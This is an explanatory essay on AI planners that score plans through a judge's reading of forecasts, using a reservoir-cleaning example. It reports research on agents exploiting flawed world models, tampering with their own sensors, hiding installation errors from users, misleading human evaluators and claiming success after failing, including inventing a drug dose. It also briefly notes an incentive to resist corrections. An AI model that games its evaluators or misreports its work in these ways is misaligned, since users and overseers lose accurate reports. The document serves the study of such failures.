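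None of this shows in the message. A neural network produces an output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, so its forecast of clear water after the enzyme can be as detailed as its forecast of clear water after aeration. A judge who knows about algal toxins might be suspicious, but that suspicion would come from the judge's own knowledge, not the forecast.

### A game that was easier inside the model

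In an early demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

One network learned to compress each frame from 10,000 randomly played games into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search was then used to find a small controller that survived as long as possible inside this model, and the controller was run in the real game.

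In early trials, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states outside the model's training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the model's internal state, as if a player could see the game engine's memory, which made the flaws easier to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

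Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, with these average scores:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
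| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player that moves at random scores 210 ± 108 in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the end inside the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the model's monsters never fire whatever the player does, so any controller looks nearly perfect there, with little need to exploit the model's errors. More randomness makes the monsters fire again and makes exploits less reliable, but too much makes the model so hard that the controller learns less from it.

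A judge who saw only the forecasts would have chosen the controller trained at temperature 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by playing the real game, but a water company can't test settings that way when a bad one could poison its reservoir.

### Longer search, worse plans

Planners still exploit learned models in this way. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested released world models that predict the results of actions in simulated navigation and robotics tasks. Its main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted final states are closest to a picture of the goal, samples again near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. A formula computes the distance to the goal directly from the prediction, so no describer can omit anything.

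In a task called Wall, the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues tested 148 problems, executing the agent's current plan after each round of search. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the plans' predicted scores kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that had been solved in at least one round.

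The damage varied widely across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way. The other six lost at most 8%, including two that lost none.

They also looked for warning signs in the forecasts. A useful warning score would rank a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one nearly every time, while chance would do so half the time. The predicted cost ranked them correctly 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance on both. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame is, so a judge looking at it would see an ordinary picture of a solved problem.

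Banning unusual actions only partly helped. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, the share of lost problems on Wall fell from 52% to 37%. On Cube it stayed at 16%, because the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

The paper's own repair is a small network that infers the action connecting two consecutive predicted states. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% and added little planning time. The method catches forecasts that don't fit their actions, but a forecast can fit its action and still be wrong, as the enzyme forecast is. The small network also learns from the same data as the world model.

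*Closing the Train-Test Gap* proposes correcting the agent's predictive model. Engineers run the planner, find out what its action sequences actually lead to, and train the model further on the results. This gives the model data on the situations the planner reaches, but it requires a safe place to try the actions.

### How well language-model agents foresee results

The simplest way to test the predictions of agents that use computers is multiple choice. *R-WoM* gave language models a screen and an action and asked which of two observations came next. The wrong answer was the most similarly worded observation from the same run. The models were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to be useful for one step, but a long plan has many chances for error. If errors were independent, even a model that was right 95% of the time at each step would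 get twenty steps in a row right only 36% of the time.

Newer tests compare the model's written prediction of the next observation with the real one. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this on 512 unseen examples per benchmark, before and after training the model to predict better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), the grader marks a prediction wrong if it adds events that didn't happen, such as the agent opening something when it only walked somewhere. This rule is sensible for planning, because a search over predictions would favour those that add imaginary progress.

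The largest of these efforts is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a pair of models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and Android phones. The team reports that the pair predicted the real environment responses that five leading models had received on nine benchmarks better than existing frontier models did.

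All these tests use actions that some agent really took. A planner chooses actions because their forecasts look good, and those forecasts may be much less accurate than its forecasts for typical actions. Tian and colleagues measured this by executing the chosen plans, and a high score on a prediction benchmark can't replace that measurement. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that accurate prediction and good decisions are different goals. Its method has the agent state what it understands about its environment and what it is unsure of, then builds training material from those statements. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained to predict the next observation, though all the models compared were from the Qwen family.

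### Agents that flatter themselves

An agent can forecast all its observations correctly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose the reservoir agent predicts only what its camera will show. It could plan to hang a photograph of clear water in front of the lens and correctly predict that the camera will show clear water. The prediction error is still large, because the predicted picture suggests a good outcome while the reservoir remains green.

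Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with a hypothetical device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power and argued that three would use the box.

One of the three agents maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

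1. Using the box is worth at least p, because the agent can set its reward to 1 whenever the box exists.
2. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box.
3. So the agent uses the box once p > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, it has to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would have the box produce the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. An agent that tries to learn as much as it can is an exception, because it learns little from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but fully prove only some of them.

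### Hibbard's answer

Bill Hibbard replied that the agent should not compute utility from its observations at all. In the design that Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model:

U(history) = Σ P(state | history) × U(state)

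An agent of this kind that hangs a photograph over its camera knows the photograph is there. Its model still contains a green reservoir, so the photograph does not raise its utility. Hibbard compares this with his own concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting happily in the kitchen, and that belief satisfies him.

He also argues that such an agent has a positive reason to keep its observations accurate. In his main example, the agent earns 1 at each step if its guess matches a hidden yes-or-no variable, and 0 otherwise. It can work out the hidden variable from two others that it observes, but it can also overwrite both observations. The variables follow a regular pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. An agent that blinded itself would gradually lose track of them, and its expected utility would fall towards 0.5, so it leaves its sensors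 alone. In another example, blinding itself would lower the agent's long-run average from 0.875 to 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges three limits. His two examples are not a general proof. An agent that has perfectly learned a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it. The designers also have to describe what they care about, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model. The agent then has to find something in the finished model that fits the description, and the design fails if nothing does.

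His examples are also favourable in a way he doesn't discuss, because the agent is rewarded for guessing correctly and so always benefits from information. An agent that is rewarded for a clean reservoir benefits from a water test only if the result could change what it does. Otherwise the test leaves the expected cleanliness unchanged. Such an agent may have little reason to check its predictions, even though it has no reason to fool itself.

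An agent that never fools itself can still be mistaken. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) says that the approach needs an accurate model, and that an inaccurate one can fail in much simpler ways. His example is that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. The enzyme plan is this kind of mistake.

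### Where the incentive comes back

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) analyzes a design similar to the external utility function. It compares an agent that predicts its future rewards with one that scores simulated futures using its present reward function. The first can gain by tampering with its reward function, but the second can't, because the present function scores every simulated future. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) similarly proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. But if the simulated futures consist of observations, the agent still has a reason to corrupt its observations.

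*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which replaced Everitt and Hutter's report, examines Hibbard's proposal under the name "belief-based rewards". It finds that these rewards can solve the problem of corrupted observations only if several conditions hold.

The reward function has to decode the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose a model stores 90% confidence that the water is safe as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a fixed reward function would then score the water as probably unsafe. If the function wrongly decodes some beliefs as predictions of good outcomes, the agent can score well by getting itself into situations that produce those beliefs.

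An agent that foresees a change to its predictive model may try to prevent it so that its future self keeps pursuing the same thing, which would give the agent a reason to resist corrections to its predictions. A proposed fix is to have the agent plan as if it will always act on its current model. It then has no incentive to influence later versions of the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

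Finally, beliefs can contain only what the agent can infer from its actions and observations. Training a model to predict camera images encourages it to represent the fish below the dam only if some possible future image would reveal what happened to them. The 2019 report gives a favourable example, a simple grid world in which an agent collecting diamonds can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Belief-based rewards work there because the camera is accurate at first and the agent can clear the lens later, so predicting its images well requires tracking where the real diamonds are.

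### Penalties for uncertainty

One way to make a planner more cautious is to subtract something from the score of a plan whose outcome is uncertain:

adjusted score = predicted value − k × estimated uncertainty

Engineers often estimate the uncertainty by training several world models and measuring how much their forecasts differ. Suppose the average forecast scores 8 for the enzyme, with a spread of 3, and 6 for aeration, with a spread of 0.5. If k is 1, subtracting the spread gives 5 for the enzyme and 5.5 for aeration, so the agent chooses aeration. But models trained on the same records can all miss the same thing. If those records contain nothing about toxins, the spread for the enzyme might be only 1, and the agent would choose the enzyme because its adjusted score would be 7.

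As with Smith and Winkler's correction, a wide search will also find plans whose uncertainty the agent underestimates. A larger k removes more of these plans, but it also rules out good plans that nobody has tried. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly thought that the uncertainty estimates built into earlier systems reduced exploitation to some extent but didn't fully solve the problem.

### Reporting a range

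The agent could also send the judge several possible outcomes with their probabilities instead of a single forecast. For the enzyme, the report might give clear water, worth 8, and toxic water, worth −2. If p is the probability of toxins, the plan's expected value is 8 − 10p, which falls below aeration's 6 once p is above 20%. A cautious judge could reject the plan at a much lower p. If the agent forecast only clear water, the judge couldn't weigh the risk of toxins.

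Some agents already consider several possible outcomes before predicting one. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning*, a trained model that talks with users does this with the replies a user might give. A judge who received all the possible replies would know more than one who received only the final prediction.

The result still depends on p, which comes from the agent. If the agent puts the risk of toxins at 5%, the enzyme scores 7.5 and wins. A judge who has only the report can't tell whether 5% is right.

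The company could check the agent's record by counting how often outcomes it had given a 5% probability actually happened. A good record offers some reassurance about the kinds of plans the company has already carried out, but less about the plan that ranks highest in a search. Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 plans a 5% risk of releasing toxins, and 50 of them would release toxins. Its estimates are right on average, but if the predicted outcomes of those 50 plans also score highest, it will always pick one of them.

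Evidence from outside the agent would help more. The company could fill a tank with reservoir water, add the enzyme and test for toxins after a week. The agent would then have data on a plan it previously had to guess about, as long as the tank behaves like the reservoir.

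## When the description omits or distorts what the agent predicts

Even if the tank tests work and the agent forecasts every reservoir plan correctly, the judge still reads a message about each forecast instead of the forecast itself. Copper scored 9 instead of −5 because the message about it left out the dead fish.

One objection to the breakpoint proposal is that every message has this weakness to some degree. No system can send a person the whole predicted future, so it has to choose a compact description. That description may score well because the plan is good, or because it leaves out bad outcomes or uses persuasive language, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

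### One message for many futures

The message "The water will be clear within a week" is true whether the fish below the dam live or die. The judge can give it only one score, which is at best an average over the futures that fit the message, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is.

Copper would be worth 9 if the fish lived, but it is worth −5 because they die. A judge who reads the message and puts the chance of dead fish at p should therefore score copper at 9 − 14p. Aeration scores 6, so even a judge who considers the risk to the fish prefers copper if p is below 3/14, or about 21%.

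More suspicion can also make the judge reject a good plan. Suppose a harmless clay would also clear the water within a week, and its message is identical to copper's. If the judge puts p at 50%, both plans score 2 and lose to aeration, although the clay is worth 9. The describer could prevent this by adding a sentence about the fish, but somebody has to realize that the judge is worried about them.

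### Omission, horizon, detail, framing and falsehood

A message can mislead in several ways. Each of these sentences might appear in a description of the copper plan:

| Problem | Sentence in the message |
|---|---|
| Omission | The water will be clear within a week. |
| Time horizon | Ten weeks from now, the water will still be clear. |
| Level of detail | There will be some effects on wildlife downstream. |
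| Favourable framing | More than 90% of the region's fish will be unharmed. |
| False statement | The fish below the dam will be unharmed. |

Every description has to stop at some date, and the choice of date can decide which plan scores higher. Suppose copper clears the water after one week but the algae return after week ten, while aeration takes six weeks and then keeps the water clear. A ten-week report would show nine clear weeks for copper and four for aeration, while a one-year report would show nine and 46. If reports always stop at ten weeks, a search will favour plans that delay harm until week eleven, provided that the delay improves the first ten weeks.

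A judge can misjudge an outcome because the description has too little detail or too much. "Some effects on wildlife" could mean a few disturbed herons or a river without fish, and a judge will probably imagine something near the milder end. A judge with ten minutes to read a 400-page report is likely to miss the loss of the fish if it appears only on page 312. Under the accounting used earlier, the vague phrase causes a description error, but missing the fish in the long report is the judge's error, because the description included the right facts.

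Favourable framing also tends to cause a judging error, as the moving message about raking did, and it often leaves something out as well. For example, a percentage for the whole region is accurate but omits that the dead fish are all in one river.

False statements are the easiest of these to disprove later, since anyone who visits the river can compare it with the message. If the message leaves out the fish, it contains no statement about them to check, and the company might learn about them later and still find that everything in the message was true.

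### Looking good and being good

The choice between copper and clay is a small case of a problem that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze mathematically. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback when the person giving feedback sees only part of what the AI did. The person compares two records, such as two log files, and forms a belief about what happened behind each. The probability of preferring the first is

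1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in apparent value))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the record that looks better. The apparent value of a record is the average value of the events that could have produced it, weighted by the person's belief in each. If the person reads the log as probably meaning success, its apparent value is high whatever really happened.

Ordinary training treats these comparisons as if the person had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it produces an agent that maximizes apparent value. An agent with an external utility function has the same aim from the start if its judge scores messages as if they described everything.

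Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of mistake. The overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way. They then compare an agent's behaviour, or policy, with the policy that is truly best, and define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation, which Emmons discussed in the interview described earlier, occurs when the agent causes more overestimation on average than the best policy would and also has a higher apparent value.
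- Overjustification occurs when the agent causes less underestimation than the best policy would, but has a lower true value.

The second failure may seem odd because it involves giving the person a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan the next steps with the advisor. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but the two have no time left to plan.

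Whenever the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't among the best-looking, at least one of these failures must occur. The argument needs only a few steps:

1. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation.
2. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so the gap between the two values is larger for it.
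3. A larger gap requires more overestimation or less underestimation.
4. More overestimation, together with the higher apparent value, is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation, together with the lower true value, is overjustification.

The result applies when the same events always produce the same record. A describer with a fixed format meets that condition if it always turns the same forecast into the same message.

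### A failed installation in a log file

Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r points.

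The user sees only the log. If it mentions the driver and nothing else, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. Let h be the probability that the user gives to a hidden failure. If the installation works half the time, r is 1 and h is 50%, the options compare as follows:

| After installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
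| Try CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The trained agent hides its errors. When the installation fails, the outcome is worth −5, but the user sees a log that could also result from the agent stopping early, and values it at −2. He does so even though he already thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. The agent benefits from hiding errors until h rises above 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. If the user minded hidden failures much more, so that r was 15, the threshold would fall to 25%.

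Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the user's suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop, because stopping is worth 1 and an honest attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But stopping produces the suspicious log, which has an apparent value of −4.4. A visible failure looks better than that, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is overjustification caused by the user's distrust.

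Lang and colleagues tested the example with a simulated user, and the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicts. In a second example, an optional package installs without leaving any message. If the user is trusting, the agent skips the package and lets the user assume it is there, but if the user is distrustful, the agent fills the log with details the user would prefer not to see. The agents mostly switched where the theory predicted, with four exceptions.

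Similarly, in the reservoir example, a judge who treats silence about the fish as a bad sign will push the agent towards plans that are easy to prove harmless, even when a better plan is available. No single level of suspicion avoids both problems unless the judge can tell which plans deserve it. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would match on average if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its environment, but they call this unrealistic.

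They also leave out the important possibility that the agent can simply tell the person how things went. In their model, the record depends on what happened. Their example of the excluded case is an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing when they are not. A describer trained on the judge's scores would be like this AI.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

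Misleading records do less damage if engineers know how the judge interprets them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. If the engineers had known what the viewers believed, they could have interpreted the feedback as approval of grasping and rewarded that in training, instead of rewarding the hand for being in front of the ball.

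Even exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so feedback can determine only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. A learner could conclude that success with error messages off is enormously valuable, and then switch them off every time. Lang and colleagues ran four tests in which ordinary training failed to find the best policy. Training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors.

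Lang and colleagues assumed that the judge has a probability for every possible sequence of events, and few people think like that. Lang and Forré use features instead, meaning general properties such as "the story is scary". Each feature has a strength in a given outcome and a weight that expresses how much the judge likes it:

value of an outcome = Σ actual strength × weight

score from the judge = Σ believed strength × weight

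If engineers know the believed strengths, they can infer the weights from the scores and then use those weights to value outcomes as they actually are.

In one example, a child named Alice rates four stories. The first contains rule-breaking and a moral lesson, each with strength 1, and she gives it −3. The second combines non-linear storytelling with a moral lesson and gets 1. The third is scary and has a moral lesson, and gets 0. The fourth has non-linear storytelling at strength 3 and moral lessons at strength 2, and gets 4. The second and fourth ratings together give non-linear storytelling a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. The first and third ratings then give weights of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she would like any mixture of these features.

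The method fails when a feature never enters the judge's beliefs. Suppose a programmer rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security hole that he doesn't notice. In all four ratings, the weight for security holes is multiplied by a believed strength of zero, so any weight fits the data equally well. An agent trained on a large positive weight would add security holes on purpose. Having the programmer rate a fifth piece of code, with a hole he does notice, solves the problem. He still misses the first hole, but the new rating shows what he thinks of such holes when he sees them.

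Lang and Forré prove more generally that the scores determine the true values if the features of every possible outcome can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features that the judge believed were present in the things he scored. This condition is also necessary if nothing is known about the weights in advance. Knowing something about them can reduce the number of ratings needed. For example, if we knew that Alice dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as she likes scary stories, ratings of three of the four stories would be enough.

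Suppose the reservoir's only features are clear water and dead fish. If a message that mentions only clear water scores 9, clear water has a weight of 9, but dead fish could still have any weight. If a second message mentions both and scores −5, dead fish must have a weight of −14. The system could then use the agent's forecast to value copper at −5, even if the describer left the fish out of later messages about copper.

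This works only if the judge hears about each kind of harm at least once and the system can find "dead fish" in the agent's forecast without relying on the describer. Someone also has to know which features the judge has in mind and what he believes after reading each message. Lang and Forré accept that nobody will know this exactly. They show that a richer model can replace the true model of the judge's beliefs if it can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true model allows, and if no ambiguity remains in the richer model. They suggest building one from large pretrained AI models, but this is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. The adding-up rule is also an assumption, since two effects together may do more harm than the sum of their separate harms.

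### Training on approval

The theory predicts that training on people's approval will sometimes improve appearances more than results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time.

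For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model that imitated people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

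Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more when they judged correctly, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. Approval rose in all three cases, while actual correctness barely changed:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
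|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators in the first row did worse than chance, since guessing between two options is wrong half the time. On programming, they spent slightly more time on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

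Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings, by making the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. If they are right, the table describes models trained in a faulty setup and is weak evidence about ordinary training. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

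### Agents that report success after failing

A newer experiment, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the question of how to train a misleading model by testing eleven already released models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave agents 200 simple tasks that involved reading, searching for or downloading files, and arranged for something to go wrong. The instructions did not pressure the agents to lie or offer a reward for lying.

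The researchers count an agent as deceptive if its final report, taken alone, makes the task look successful when the full record of its actions shows that it failed. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive. An agent counts as honest if it makes something up but says so, or if the file it invents contains any hint that the contents are artificial. GPT-5 did the grading, although it was also one of the models tested.

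| What went wrong | What the agent failed to disclose | Average rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It couldn't open the file | The failure | 62.5% | 27.5%, 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | The missing information | 76.4% | 55%, 90% |
| It couldn't open the file, but a similar one was nearby | Its use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5%, 90% |
| It had no tool to download the file | The failed download | 72.0% | 30%, 97.5% |
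| The file to download didn't exist | The failed download | 60.7% | 0%, 82.5% |

In the two download tasks, the agents also invented a file and passed it off as the real one, in 22% of cases in one task and 45% in the other. An innocent mistake seems unlikely in some of the logs. In one medical task, the agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

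GPT-5 had the 0% rate in the last row. It often created a file there too, but always stated that the contents were artificial. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because of measures against deception that OpenAI describes in GPT-5's system card, a document about the model's testing and safety. On other tasks, GPT-5 still failed to disclose an unreadable file in 62.5% of cases and a missing download tool in 72.5%. According to Lang and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier system card for o1 also shows that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important.

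Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the models with high rates of undisclosed failures. Many tasks had required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement cut the rate from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Agents seem more likely to supply an answer when the format has room for nothing else. Anyone designing a describer risks the same problem if its reports have headings only for water clarity, cost and time.

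Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual helped about as much. The share of misleading reports fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM.

This may happen partly because developers train models to give answers that look complete and helpful. Guo and colleagues also point out that a failed tool usually produces only a line of text, which an agent can treat as a minor glitch and work around. All eleven models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The researchers also chose tasks that the agents couldn't complete as asked, so the rates don't measure how often such situations come up in normal use.

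### From reports to forecasts

Wen and colleagues tested outputs that already existed, and Guo and colleagues tested reports on actions the agents had already taken. The judge of an external utility function reads about actions that no one has taken yet. The figures may not apply to such forecasts, for which the rate could be higher or lower.

An agent has more freedom to misreport a forecast than a past action. If it falsely claims to have downloaded a file, the error can be found in its log, and a user who opens the file may notice that something is wrong, but there is no log to check for a claim about next month's fish. On the other hand, the agents in Guo and colleagues' study had failed at something the user had asked for, and could make the task look finished by not mentioning the failure. An agent that describes several possible plans hasn't failed at anything yet, so it could report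 honestly that one plan would kill the fish and then recommend another. It has a reason to hide the harm if its training has taught it to prefer messages with high scores, or if the harmful plan is the one it has put the most work into.

Measuring the problem is also harder for forecasts. Guo and colleagues could compare each report with a complete record of what the agent did, but a forecast has to be compared with the agent's prediction, which is usually in a form that people can't read. Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully solve this. If the company doses the reservoir and the fish die, an agent that never mentioned the fish may have concealed what it expected, or it may have failed to predict their deaths.

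Researchers could get around this by supplying the prediction themselves. They could brief an agent on what each plan would do, including the dead fish, and ask it to describe the plans to a judge whose score decides which one goes ahead. Omitting a harm mentioned in the briefing would then be a description error, since the agent had been told about it. The test would cover only harms that people already know how to describe.

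## When the agent and the judge use different concepts

An agent can foresee a harm, report it honestly and still fail to inform the judge. Suppose the reservoir agent learned about the river from sensor readings alone. It tracks forty quantities to predict those readings, and none of them is "fish". For copper, it reports that quantity 17 will fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The report is accurate, but the judge can't tell whether the change is good or bad. The describer could substitute the nearest ordinary phrase, such as "less life in the river", but quantity 17 might also fall when the water warms and the insects leave.

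A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses. When the agent and the judge use different concepts, researchers call this an ontology mismatch. In the breakpoint proposal, a mismatch could affect any query to the judge.

### Labelling won games of Go

A commenter on the breakpoint proposal started with a case where the mismatch does little harm. A Go-playing AI takes its values from a weak player who often can't tell who is ahead. The AI represents board positions and functions that assign numbers to them, but it has no concept of winning. The player can still generate many obviously won positions, give those a high value and give everything else a low one. The AI will then win by steering the game into one of those positions and stopping there, though it may pass up less obvious wins along the way.

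This works because you can look at any board position the AI considers, and whether it is a win depends only on the stones. But to define an everyday goal such as "having coffee" in physical terms, you would need some property of an arrangement of atoms, as *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* points out. It compares this to defining "cat" as a property of pixels. Nobody building an image recognizer would try to write that definition, and anyone who could write it wouldn't need the recognizer.

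An AI that acts in the world does not share such a board with its judge, and it forms whatever internal states are useful to it. The commenter worried that the AI could operate without any internal state that matches what people care about, so people would have nothing to label.

The proposal's author replied that the scheme requires only interpretability. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the AI also has to "meet you halfway" by learning the right concept, and has to avoid spurious concepts that fit its data but fail in new situations. Neither happens by default, so someone has to design for both.

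The author then suggested two solutions. First, people could translate the human concept into a statement that uses the AI's concepts. The AI has an incentive to model the world in detail, and if people had access to the whole model but couldn't tell whether it predicted the end of the world, the author wouldn't call the model very interpretable. Second, the judge could refuse to score descriptions that are too strange to understand, so the AI would have to use reasonably familiar concepts to get any answers.

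Translation works if the agent has the information in another form. Suppose the agent has no variable for fish but tracks the oxygen and copper levels along the river. A biologist could work out from those levels whether the fish would survive, just as a strong Go player can recognize a win from the stones. But if the agent tracks only the clarity and depth of the reservoir, nothing in its model depends on whether the fish survive, so no translation can recover that information.

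Refusal gives the agent a reason to find acceptable descriptions, but it doesn't supply the missing concept. The describer might learn that the judge accepts "less life in the river", whether or not the phrase fits.

### De Blanc's translation between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies a version of the problem that is small enough to calculate. An agent has a utility function defined on the states of one model, then adopts a better model with different states. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all.

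De Blanc's solution is a map, φ, from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

U′(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

An external utility function has the same form. The describer acts as φ, restating the agent's prediction in terms the judge knows, and the judge acts as U.

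To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a reverse map from the old model to the new one. The best pair is the one that lets each model imitate the other most closely:

1. Start from a state in the new model and translate it into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare the observations that the two models predict.

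A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch. It measures mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The third column below gives the translated values for this goal. The last column applies the same map to an invented goal, standing at a charger in the old second cell.

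| New cell | Old counterpart | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
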